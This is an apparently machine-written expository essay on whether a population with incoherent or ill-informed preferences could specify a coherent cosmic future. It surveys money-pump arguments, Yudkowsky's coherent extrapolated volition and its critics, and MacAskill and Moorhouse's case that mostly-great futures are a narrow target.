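# Whether a population with incoherent or ill-informed preferences can specify a coherent long-run future

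## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Whether ordinary people could decide the long-run future of civilisation is a question for both moral philosophy and social choice theory, the study of how groups turn many people's preferences into one decision. The question has become a practical one for writers who think that some technology, usually advanced artificial intelligence, could one day carry out very large plans. The difficulty is that people disagree with one another, contradict themselves, and know little about most of what they would be deciding.

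Suppose someone asks everyone alive what should happen to the galaxies beyond our own, and then carries out the answer, whatever it is. The astronomy paper *A Map of the Universe* estimates that the observable universe contains about 170 billion bright galaxies. Most of them are permanently out of reach because space is expanding and the more distant ones recede too fast for any rocket or signal to catch. Even so, a radio signal from Earth will eventually pass about two thousand billion billion stars.

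Some people would want inhabited planets around those stars, while others would want the stars left alone. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) observes that on certain environmentalist views the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable cosmos as an "eternal nature preserve". Anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than a barren rock would see that preserve as the loss of nearly all the value the future could have had. Many people have presumably never thought about what should happen to those stars.

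### Consistent, endorsed, good

An answer to the question about the galaxies can succeed or fail on three separate criteria that are easy to confuse: whether the instruction is consistent, so that carrying out one part does not rule out another; whether the population endorses the result on reflection; and whether the result is good.

Consistency is cheap. An order to turn every reachable galaxy into paperclips contains no contradiction, and hardly anyone would endorse it.

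A less silly example comes from *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk* (Stein-Perlman, 2021), a forum post about what people would do with a very powerful AI that obeyed them. It imagines a bargain called Earthly Utopia, in which civilisation lasts ten billion years on Earth and almost everyone lives better than anyone has so far, but humans may never use resources from outside the solar system. Stein-Perlman thought that almost any group of people would choose this over the status quo, but that wiser versions of them would probably call it the worst mistake ever, because it gives up an astronomical number of other worlds. If he was right, the instruction is consistent and people want it now, but they would not endorse it on reflection. Both predictions are guesses, and he later marked the post as no longer endorsed. One reader replied that most depictions of humanity's future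 feature expansion into space, so people may be less content to stay at home than he supposed.

A population can also endorse a future that isn't good. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) takes from David Hume the point that someone can be fully informed and reason soundly about means while pursuing any end, including harm to themselves or others. A population could learn every relevant fact, think hard, and still agree on a future that is cruel to somebody outside it.

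Philosophers who deny that there are objective moral facts will want to know what "good" adds here. MacAskill suggests that they can take "the correct moral view" to mean the preferences they themselves would have after ideal reflection. Goodness is then a sort of endorsement by whoever is judging, and the population may reach different preferences through its own reflection.

An inconsistent instruction need not lead to a bad result, either. If people demand both that every galaxy be full of life and that every galaxy stay empty, whoever has to obey them may stop and wait, and waiting could turn out to be the best choice.

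### Incoherence

Coherent preferences are preferences that a person or group could act on all together without contradiction. The standard way to show what goes wrong without them is the money pump, which Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells as a story set in 1955. A dean has three contracts on his desk:

- A, a full professorship at $5,000
- B, an associate professorship at $5,500
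- C, an assistant professorship at $6,000

The candidate holds contract A. He prefers A to B, and B to C, because each time he gains prestige for only a little less money. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. So he pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean is offering him C again.

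A candidate who knows the dean's plan can escape this version by reasoning backwards. If he ever holds B, he will pay to get A back, so swapping C for B would leave him with A minus the bribe. He prefers C to that, so he takes C and stops.

Gustafsson answers by changing the order of the offers. The dean now begins by asking for a small payment to settle on A at once. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B, and if he refuses again, C. If he refuses all three offers, he keeps A for free. But at the last offer he would take C, since he prefers it to A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. So at the opening offer he must either pay for A or end up with B, and he prefers to pay if the payment is small enough. He pays for A even though he could have kept it for free and knew the whole plan in advance.

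If a population's preferences are incoherent, a planner who acted on each one in turn would have no natural place to stop. With galaxies at stake, the planner would permanently use up energy, matter and time.

Intelligent people can have cyclic preferences like these. Someone who can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, may choose the smaller amount each time to cut down on sugar, yet prefer three lumps to one because they can taste that difference. It is less clear how often real people have cyclic preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined earlier experiments in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) and concluded that there was no unambiguous evidence of such preferences in individuals. In *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2016), Butler and Pogrebna then found pairs of lotteries over which cycles could be the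 most common pattern, though they had designed the lotteries with cycles in mind. These findings do not justify assuming that most people's preferences are cyclic.

Looser kinds of inconsistency are much easier to find. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. Her driving suggests a different view about speed and pollution than her answers to a questionnaire would. Baum also cites a review of studies that measured how steeply people discount the future, meaning how much less they value a gain for each year they must wait. The rates ranged from −6% a year, which makes later gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes them worth nothing. Some of that spread reflects what the researchers asked about, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to how they measured the rates.

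Incoherence can also arise between people whose own preferences are consistent. The person who wants a nature preserve and the person who wants inhabited planets may each be consistent, but the same galaxy can't satisfy both. Voting does not always help, since majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when no single voter does.

### Ignorance

Some ignorance is about plain facts. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early essay on what a superintelligent AI should be for, describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request but would not help him.

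People can also lack any idea of what an option would be like. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a future full of "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss with no real autonomy or growth. The main theories of wellbeing differ on whether that future would be wonderful or empty. If only conscious experience counts, it may be close to the best possible use of resources, but if knowledge and friendship also count, it may lose almost everything of value. The theories rarely conflict in ordinary life, because money, health and education help people according to all of them. People therefore get little practice in choosing between the theories, and facts about the machines might not settle the question.

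The deepest ignorance is of moral considerations that a person has never encountered. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what he would want in an AI's code. Besides learning facts, Fred would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. That would take years of education, and he might become someone his present self would not recognise. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the historical examples of slavery and the subjugation of women, whose wrongness was often not obvious at the time, even to the victims. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a post on the Alignment Forum, invites readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their particular morals in place two thousand years ago.

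### Terms for preferences and procedures

A *stated preference* is what a person says or votes for when asked. An *informed preference* is what the same person would prefer after learning the relevant facts. An *idealised preference* is what the person would prefer after fuller improvement, such as complete information, clear reasoning and long reflection, though philosophers disagree about which improvements to include. Fred's stated preference is for box A and his informed preference is for box B. What he would put into the code of an AI after years of study is closer to an idealised preference. Usage varies, and Gabriel uses "informed preferences" to mean preferences that are rational as well as informed.

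The *control interface* is the procedure that turns a population's wishes into instructions. It includes who gets a say, what they are asked, how the questions are worded and ordered, when people answer, the rule that combines their answers (the *aggregation rule*), and what happens if no one agrees. Baum divides a similar set of choices into standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what the views are) and aggregation.

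Even "ask everyone alive" leaves much of this open. About a quarter of humanity is under fifteen, and someone must decide whether toddlers answer for themselves or their parents answer for them. The population can't settle the procedure by voting on it, because somebody must first decide who votes and how. Baum's example is women's suffrage in the United States, where the men who already had the vote had to extend it to women. People with a stake in the outcome have reason to interfere at this stage. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, warns that standing, measurement and aggregation are all open to manipulation.

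### What an arbitrary population adds

Nobody picked the people in the galaxy case for their wisdom or kindness, so a method for turning their wishes into instructions has to work for whatever preferences they have. Gabriel lists several awkward kinds of preference. People have preferences about others' private lives and sometimes want to see others fail. People who have had hard lives may want little because they have learned to expect little.

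Excluding the worst offenders requires someone to decide who they are, and Baum notes how much ideas of madness and mental illness have changed over time. A method that produces a coherent plan only when people are agreeable does not solve the problem for an arbitrary population. Even a method that always produces a coherent plan could produce a terrible one if the population is cruel enough.

### What cosmic scale adds

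Decisions about galaxies may be irreversible, unlike most political decisions, which can be undone with some difficulty. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on the strategies of far-future civilisations, cosmic expansion will eventually separate all groups of galaxies that gravity does not hold together. In about 100 billion years our Local Group will be isolated. If a civilisation had spread more widely, some of its parts could never contact each other again, so a correction made in one part could not reach the others.

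The practical deadline could come far sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the first wave of settlers may capture essentially all the resources anyone will ever have, because star systems may be easier to defend than to seize. If resources go to whoever arrives first, a few fast movers could keep nearly everything.

Most of those the decision affects could not take part in it. Future people do not exist yet, and animals cannot answer questions about their preferences. But if there are ever digital minds with moral claims, anyone able to copy them could produce enough to outvote everybody else. Someone living now would have to speak for those who cannot take part, which adds another choice to the control interface.

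Scale also magnifies small differences in aim. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a planner who discounts each successive year by 2% with one who does not discount at all. Suppose a plan adds one unit of value next year but removes half a unit from every year between 2300 and a million years from now. The losses add up to about 0.44 units for the discounting planner, who therefore accepts the plan, but to roughly 500,000 units for the other. (The essays start the losses in 2250, but the discounted losses would then be about 1.2 units and both planners would reject the plan, so this example starts them later.) A difference of two percentage points, which would hardly matter in short-term planning, decides nearly all the value at stake. Gabriel makes the related point that a machine optimising an almost correct objective can still produce a disastrous outcome.

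### Three positions

One answer is to act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which Yudkowsky proposed under the name coherent extrapolated volition. Another response is to expect that popular wishes, even if fully granted, would miss most of what the future could be worth, as Stein-Perlman feared about Earthly Utopia. Others would do without a single shared plan. They would either let different groups pursue different futures or keep the options open, as in MacAskill's "viatopia", a state of society where many moral views flourish and people have not yet settled on a destination.

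## The case for acting on what people would want if they knew more

Fred asked for box A, but the diamond he wanted was in box B, so he would later wish he had picked box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision was for box A but his volition was for box B.

Nobody can see a volition directly, so Yudkowsky imagines an AI that predicts it. The AI takes a model of Fred's mind, adds what it knows that Fred doesn't, and works out what he would then choose. In the box example, this is so easy that people skip the step and just say Fred wants box B. Predicting what the hunter-gatherer Fred would put into an AI's code is much harder.

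Yudkowsky would let friends act on what each other would want if they knew more only in easy cases, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering with them for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands. But Yudkowsky thinks other precautions apply to anything powerful enough to grant every wish. Suppose a genie tries to explain why Fred's wish is dangerous, Fred orders it to stop arguing, and it grants the wish, which kills him. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between that and shooting him.

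### The definition, clause by clause

Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a superintelligent AI should start by working out the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind. He defined this as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. Each clause describes a different change to the people whose wishes the AI predicts.

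Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew more, he would ask for box B. The case gets harder if Fred refuses to consider that the diamond could be in box B, and refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls a wish like that muddled.

*Thought faster* covers people who have the facts but haven't worked through them. Someone might plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would see and prefer a simpler way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends the clause to thinking better as well as faster.

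Most of the moral improvement in extrapolated volition comes from the clause "were more the people we wished we were." In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but makes up a story that Steve hurts other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve. This conclusion is easier to accept because it overrules Fred by his own standard, but that also means the clause only helps with people who want to be better. If Fred were proud of his hatred, the AI would have much less basis for overruling him.

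Yudkowsky included the phrase *had grown up farther together* because people change by spending time and arguing with each other. Without it, the AI would predict what each person would become after making every decision alone. He also wanted the prediction to include the social forces that make people nicer. He granted that nobody could predict real social interaction exactly, but thought predicting it was no harder than predicting one person's volition.

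Other parts of the definition cover how the AI should act on its predictions. If the future depends on decisions humanity has not yet made, the AI should leave the options open. If people's wishes interfere with one another, it should act only on those that cohere. People may also want the AI to ignore some of their desires, so it should settle which ones before determining what they want done. They may even want it to replace the whole process, which is why Yudkowsky calls the process an "initial dynamic." The replacement could be a legislature or a constitution that involves no extrapolation.

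### How much a wish counts

Yudkowsky uses three quantities to describe why some wishes are harder to predict than others. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the best available forecast gives Fred a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred will not want the banana if he gets it but will complain if he doesn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now. At a short distance Fred would agree as soon as he heard the explanation, at a medium distance he would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious, and at a long distance he would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

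These quantities affect how many people have to agree before the AI acts. Agreement counts for more when more people share it, feel strongly about it, and have settled views. Opposition reduces its weight, but muddled opposition reduces it less. A minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. The essay gives no formula for this, and Yudkowsky called the three quantities ad hoc.

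Yudkowsky also made it easier to stop something than to bring it about, so ruling out one narrow kind of future takes much less agreement than steering everyone into one. A fairly weak consensus could forbid turning the galaxies into paperclips, but only a very strong one could order a particular civilisation around every star. Distance and spread also weaken the case for doing something faster than the case for preventing it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

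In Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI that finds too much spread and muddle must not guess. It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. He wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely if humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate at all.

He then changed his mind about the weighting rules before finishing the essay, and left both versions in. He decided that he had confused a process for finding out what people want with a description of a pleasant world run by such a process, and that the weighting rules belonged to the pleasant world. In the starting process they could do harm, because people who wanted to get rid of a rule requiring compromise would first have to compromise on how to get rid of it. He allowed that the rules might still appear at the start if they didn't cause this kind of inertia. The 60% and the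 10% therefore only illustrate how a coherent volition might work, and the proposal has no definite aggregation rule.

### Why the wishes of everyone

The programmers of such an AI could have it act only on what they themselves would want if they knew more. Yudkowsky thinks they are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it fair that he should own the world, and who objects that a process including everybody is unfair to him. Yudkowsky tests advice about who should be in charge by deleting the adviser's own name from it. Under this test Dennis can't recommend himself, and hardly anyone else will recommend him.

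In a longer argument, Yudkowsky (2004) considers builders whose values one abhors. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear ruining the future of Islam by mistake. To decide what precautions to take, they ask what they would tell an atheistic American Jew who was building the same machine. They could tell him to study the Qur'an and carry out what it says, but he would ignore them. He would heed only advice that he would also want them to follow.

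Yudkowsky thinks that even people who would prefer to include only Muslims would tell him not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate a version of himself who knew more and had thought longer. They would still worry that this version kept too many of his mistakes, so they would tell him to include the whole world, since they could not persuade him to include only Muslims. He would want them to do the same if the choice were theirs.

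The argument is persuasive for builders who suspect they are wrong about something important. It gives builders who are certain no reason to accept it, and Yudkowsky excludes them by assumption. He also admits he doesn't know whether the remaining, cautious builders would find something to fight over.

Yudkowsky would include everyone in the extrapolation, though many people's first reaction is that other people are rotten. He replies that anyone who makes this complaint is comparing people with a nicer humanity that a human mind imagined. Even if everyone is rotten, the idea of something better has to come from rotten people. When people imagine a horrible future that others might choose, they recoil from it, and he wants the extrapolation to use whatever in them recoils.

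This is a good answer to someone who thinks everyone is equally bad, but a weaker one to someone who thinks most people are bad and a few are not. Suppose only 20% of people care about being nice, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them, since the rule would not hurt the people voting on it. They might also strip the 20% of their vote. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility".

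Yudkowsky refuses to write a bill of rights into the AI's starting process. He expects that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that al-Qaeda programmers building an AI would write their own list. He also rejects giving more weight to the wise, because somebody would have to decide who is wise, and programmers who defined wisdom themselves would be "taking over the world by proxy". If even the wisest people alive are not wise enough, the AI would have to work out what they would want if they knew more, and it may as well do that for everyone.

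### Voting, private wishes and the Last Judge

A direct vote is the simplest way to count everyone, but Yudkowsky objects that people's decisions don't yet match their volitions. A vote cast now would have some influence on the extrapolation, but if the voter's later self would predictably be horrified by the result, that later self's judgment may override the vote. He expects the gap between decisions and volitions to shrink as people learn more, until they can decide by ordinary vote. He offers no test for when that has happened, and the AI making the predictions would presumably be the judge.

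Another possibility is to give each person his own extrapolated wish instead of extrapolating humanity collectively. Yudkowsky thinks this might be a fine outcome, but he would not start with it. A collective process could still decide to let everyone go their own way, whereas separate individuals would have no way to change the rules that separate them, so any mistake in those rules would last forever. In his example, an AI that extrapolated a six-month-old baby alone might find no wish to become an ordinary human, since that idea belongs to the parents, and might turn the baby into some kind of super-infant. The programmers would also have to decide in advance whether chimpanzees count as individuals.

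One correspondent replied that a collective process can coerce people, which seemed wrong to him whatever the majority wanted. Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he would be wrong to design a process that allows this. He chose a collective process because he was unsure and thought a collective start was easier to reverse. But his own case of the 80% and the 20% weakens this defence, because a majority that took away the minority's vote would also have taken an irreversible step.

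Someone could check the result before the AI carries it out. Yudkowsky calls this person the Last Judge, a broad-minded volunteer who looks at the predicted future and answers only yes or no. But even a good future would probably look terrible to the judge. Yudkowsky compares the judge to a person in 1800 looking at America in 2000, who might have said no. Abolitionists would have been glad that slavery was gone, but most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have begun to doubt abolition itself if it led to this. Without a judge, however, a mistake in the programming would go unchecked.

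Yudkowsky did not settle whether a Last Judge is necessary, but he did limit what the programmers may do: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They may refuse to run the AI, but they may not adjust it until they like the answer. He would give them about three attempts with different definitions, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, because choosing one of three options conveys log₂ 3 bits of information. This excludes the influence they have already had in choosing where the process starts, which he expected could be very large.

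### Later versions

Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that he might scrap the idea within a year, but he kept it. The fullest later account is *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays. Its short definition is what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control. The AI acts to the extent that most people, improved in this way, would predictably want the same things. This definition omits the 2004 condition that people had "grown up farther together".

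According to the article, nobody should try coherent extrapolated volition with the first powerful AI they build, because the goal is too complicated to get right at the first attempt. The first AI should do some limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger, and people might agree in advance to try coherent extrapolated volition with the second.

It also addresses incoherent preferences. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three and see which one the person takes, work out which they would enjoy most, or leave the choice alone and just check that the pizza is safe to eat. The helper could also explain the cycle and ask what the person wants done about it, although the answer might depend on the explanation. Refusing to help because the preferences are circular would be silly. This is a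 sensible account of helping one person choose a pizza, but for an irreversible decision about galaxies, these methods could lead to very different futures, and someone would still have to choose a method.

Arbital also has a more elaborate answer to the worry about a rotten majority. It keeps the idea of a judge, but replaces the volunteer with the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project:

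1. The AI extrapolates everyone, and the contributors' extrapolated wishes approve or reject the result as a whole.
2. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out those parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everybody else's welfare if they had unchecked power.
3. The contributors' wishes approve or reject this second result. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely.

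People whose selfish parts the AI has left out have little ground to complain that it acted without their consent, since those parts would have acted without other people's consent. The contributors can't edit either result, but only they get a veto. That veto departs from the rule that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

The idea now has a smaller place in Yudkowsky's writing. *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still gives it as their own answer to the title question. They would have the AI look for places where people would converge, and fall back on shared principles for handling disagreement where people would not. But they consider the topic mostly a distraction for now. They argue that nobody can reliably give an AI any particular goal, and that treating superintelligence as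 a prize to share out encourages people to race for it. Their stated aim is only to solve enough problems that the outcome is unlikely to be catastrophically bad.

### Whether the wishes would cohere

Critics have long objected that there is no reason to expect improved versions of billions of people to agree. Yudkowsky replies in part that "coherent" means the AI should act on whichever extrapolated wishes fit together, not that the wishes will fit together. He accepts that the answer may be "Humanity doesn't want anything in this sense", and he forbids forcing the process to give a different one.

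Yudkowsky also gives reasons to expect some agreement. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. He argues that hatreds tend to cancel out, as when Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hate each other, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. But hatreds cancel only when they point in opposite directions with similar force. If nearly everyone despises the same small group, their wishes add up too. A strong objection from that group might block the harm under the weighting rules of 2004, but Yudkowsky decided he could not rely on those rules at the start.

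Other critics reject the assumptions behind the proposal. *Societal and technological progress* (2025), which compares moral progress to sewing an ever-changing quilt, argues that coherent extrapolated volition treats disagreement as a kind of mistake and assumes that "something true and deep" is waiting to be discovered. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) similarly objects to the idea of a hidden goal for humanity, and holds that people instead have the particular morality of their own culture. It interprets Yudkowsky's story of the terrorists and the atheist as one in which both sides discover that they share a single extrapolated volition.

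That reading goes too far. The two sides agree on a procedure, and the terrorists still expect it to lead to the triumph of Islam. Yudkowsky also thought it "quite unlikely" that a grand unifying theory of morality exists, and expected people to find answers by making decisions. Arbital compares the two sides to honest scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but accept the same experiment as a way to settle it. The comparison is of limited help because the electron has a mass whether or not the scientists agree, and the critics are right that there may be no such fact about what everyone would want.

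If people agree on only a few things, the proposal becomes a way to avoid disasters. Arbital's example is that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and leave the second alone. Pizza is a convenient example because each person can order their own, whereas a galaxy can't be both a nature preserve and full of inhabited planets. A commenter on the article points out that many people have preferences about the world as well as their own lives, and that satisfying any of these uses resources somebody else wants for another purpose.

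In such cases the AI should keep options open, which may be wise but does not give the population a plan for the galaxies. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes designing AI to support human flourishing, accepts this. It takes as its target many actors with different goals, and does not assume that human flourishing points to one coherent endpoint. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more pessimistic, and argue that reflection would not bring most people to the same values.

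### Whose wishes to include

The result may also depend on whom the AI extrapolates. Yudkowsky chooses every living human. The same comment under Arbital's article lists people who would object. One wants to include every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Another, who is rich, wants people's influence to depend on the power they have now. A third would include everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children would include future generations.

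Arbital argues that living people are the easiest group to agree on when choosing whose wishes an AI should extrapolate. They can support or oppose the project, while the dead can't, and if the living would want on reflection to include the dead, the AI can do so later. Animals can gain protection in the same way, through the people who care about them. If the AI extrapolated animals' wishes directly, it might find that they wanted to become tyrants over other animals, and by then they might outvote everyone else. Young children and tribes that have never heard of AI can't help or hinder the project either, but they are included because leaving out powerless living people seems unkind and they will have to live with the result.

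The comment contains a strong argument against this. If the purpose is to prevent a fight, the natural approach would be to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to start one. Equal votes take much of the influence away from investors, regulators and researchers, the people best placed to cause trouble. Equality may still be the fairest rule, but showing that requires a moral argument, and the hope of avoiding conflict is not one.

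Including everyone also means including people who want others to suffer. Cederborg raised this problem in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), which discusses a version where extrapolated people bargain over the outcome as if in a parliament, and a lottery makes one of them dictator if the talks fail. Suppose that 1% of these extrapolated people want to create a hell for everyone else, and the other 99% all want the same good future. If the majority values the good future at +1, an empty universe at 0 and hell at −100, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to them, slightly less than an empty universe. The majority would therefore give the 1% control of the entire future in exchange for a promise not to create hell.

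Yudkowsky accepted the point in a note added to Arbital's article in 2023. He wrote that anyone who could miss it, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to carry out the proposal. Cederborg's remedy is to give each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. That would help people who already exist, but it is less clear how it would protect artificial minds that a cruel majority might create later.

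Nobody knows whether there are enough such people to matter. Habryka argued in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) that even the extrapolated wishes of a man who has done terrible things would probably be tolerable. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* takes the other side, and one commenter on it guesses that around 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure, the same share as in the example above. Nobody has measured what such people would want after the improvements that Yudkowsky describes, so the claims in both posts are little more than personal expectations.

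### Whether anyone could carry it out

Yudkowsky never claimed to know how to build a system that works out what people would want if they knew more. He wrote that an attempt to program it in the ordinary way would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", and that a generally intelligent AI would have to learn what to do. According to Arbital, even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and depends on values. A working system could also do harm, because a prediction detailed enough to be accurate might contain a simulated person who could suffer. Banning such simulations might bias the predictions.

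Yudkowsky argues that rough predictions may be enough. An AI might predict what a whole population would want more reliably than what any one member would want, much as a pollster can forecast an election without knowing how a particular person will vote. He imagines the AI reporting with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated humanity would agree on some proposal. He thought this might be enough for emergency help, and he preferred an AI that gave such help and left people to decide their own futures. The same prediction would be much weaker grounds for a permanent decision about distant galaxies. Nobody could check the AI's predictions the way pollsters check forecasts against election results, because nobody has a sample of extrapolated people.

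*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, objects that coherent extrapolated volition depends on solving the whole problem of extrapolation first. It instead proposes minimum requirements of accuracy, competence, honesty and predictable rules. These help with almost any goal, and people can test some of them against outside evidence today. They would also bind the AI whatever people's idealised preferences turned out to be. For example, they would rule out a kindly deception that coherent extrapolated volition would allow if the AI concluded that an improved humanity would approve. This is an advantage for anyone who has to build something now. But an honest and competent AI would still need to know what to do with the galaxies, and *Position* leaves decisions above the minimum to a plurality of values.

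Another way to make the target more definite is to ground human values in biology. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025), Dearnaley found Yudkowsky's definition too loose. He argued that without superhuman intelligence, it is very hard to tell whether the extrapolation converges and whether it has only one possible result. He proposed defining human values as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer. He would count every person about equally, because people evolved to live in cooperative groups with a sense of fairness, and trade now connects the whole species.

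Values defined in this way give only a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked. Killing everyone ranks near the bottom. Evolution allows a range of balances between individual rights and group cohesion, and societies have chosen different ones. Dearnaley concludes that an AI should take great care to avoid extinction and other irreversible choices.

He admits that evolutionary psychology is immature and that many of its hypotheses are hard to test. He also gives the geography of Jupiter's moons as an example of a subject on which evolved intuitions have little or nothing to offer. If so, they are unlikely to help anyone planning a cosmic future to rank different uses of other galaxies.

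One critic replied that evolved values conflict and include ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe, while concern for all humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley answered that his definition covers only what the great majority of people share. That removes some of the conflict, but most people may share a preference for their own group.

Dearnaley also needs a rule for evolved desires that now harm people, such as the love of sugar and fat. Evolutionary theory predicts such mismatches but provides no rule for whether an AI should indulge them. For these cases he returns to something like coherent extrapolated volition. He thinks the AI should discuss with people what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were also better evolved for the world they now live in, though perhaps only up to a point.

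## The case that popular wishes would miss most of what the future could be worth

Stein-Perlman worried that people would happily settle for Earthly Utopia. He thought that if humanity survived and kept control of very powerful AI, the future would almost certainly be wonderful by ordinary human standards but would probably still waste most of what was possible. Few people want whatever would be best for the universe as a whole, so politicians have little reason to pursue it. Strong public support is much easier to imagine for a familiar goal than for a plan to use billions of galaxies. Stein-Perlman no longer endorses the post, but MacAskill and Moorhouse reached a similar conclusion in 2025 through a longer argument.

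The argument is that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value available, and that people probably would not agree to aim for it even after a lot of reflection. If the claim about reflection is right, replacing people's stated preferences with idealised ones would not solve the problem.

### A narrow target

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) values possible futures on a scale where human extinction is 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach is 1. It defines that best future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a mostly-great future as one worth more than 0.5.

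Gambles define the values between extinction, at 0, and the best feasible future, at 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the two. A future that falls short of mostly great is therefore no better than that coin toss.

Some futures seem too good to have missed most of what the future could be worth. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, living on Earth or beyond it, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science keeps advancing, people bargain instead of fighting wars, and animals hardly suffer. Many people would presumably choose this over a coin toss that might kill everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view is not intuitively obvious. They also point out that a gamble can be better in their sense and still be wrong to take, for example because it risks other people's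 lives.

They think everyone in a common-sense utopia could be happy and never notice its serious flaws. Its population might be tiny compared with what the galaxies could support. Its people might own digital minds, or might ban the most valuable goods as unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use multiplication to show how one flaw could ruin an otherwise good future. Suppose a future gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of six things that matter, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and its value is the product of the scores. If the scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, the average is 0.78 but the product is only 0.021. Raising the 0.03 to 0.93 would raise the product to 0.66. A future can also fall short without a very low score on anything, since 0.85 on all six gives a product of 0.38.

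In ordinary life, too, a person with good friends, interesting work and plenty of money may have severe depression, and her life may then be closer to an average one than to the best lives people lead.

In a version of the model with five independent scores that vary at random, the average future is worth about 0.03 and a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures would reach half the value of the one at the 99.9th percentile.

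This result depends heavily on the scores being independent. If all five always rose and fell together, about 13% of futures would reach half the value of one at the 99.9th percentile. Some connection seems likely, because a society that is careful about how it treats animals might also be careful about how it treats digital minds. On the other hand, the model is too optimistic in leaving out negative scores, because it can't represent a future worse than extinction, such as one in which people fill the galaxies with suffering wildlife. Nobody knows how many things matter, and with ten independent scores the average would fall to about 0.001.

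### Which moral views make the target narrow

The range of futures that would achieve most of the possible value is narrowest if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible.

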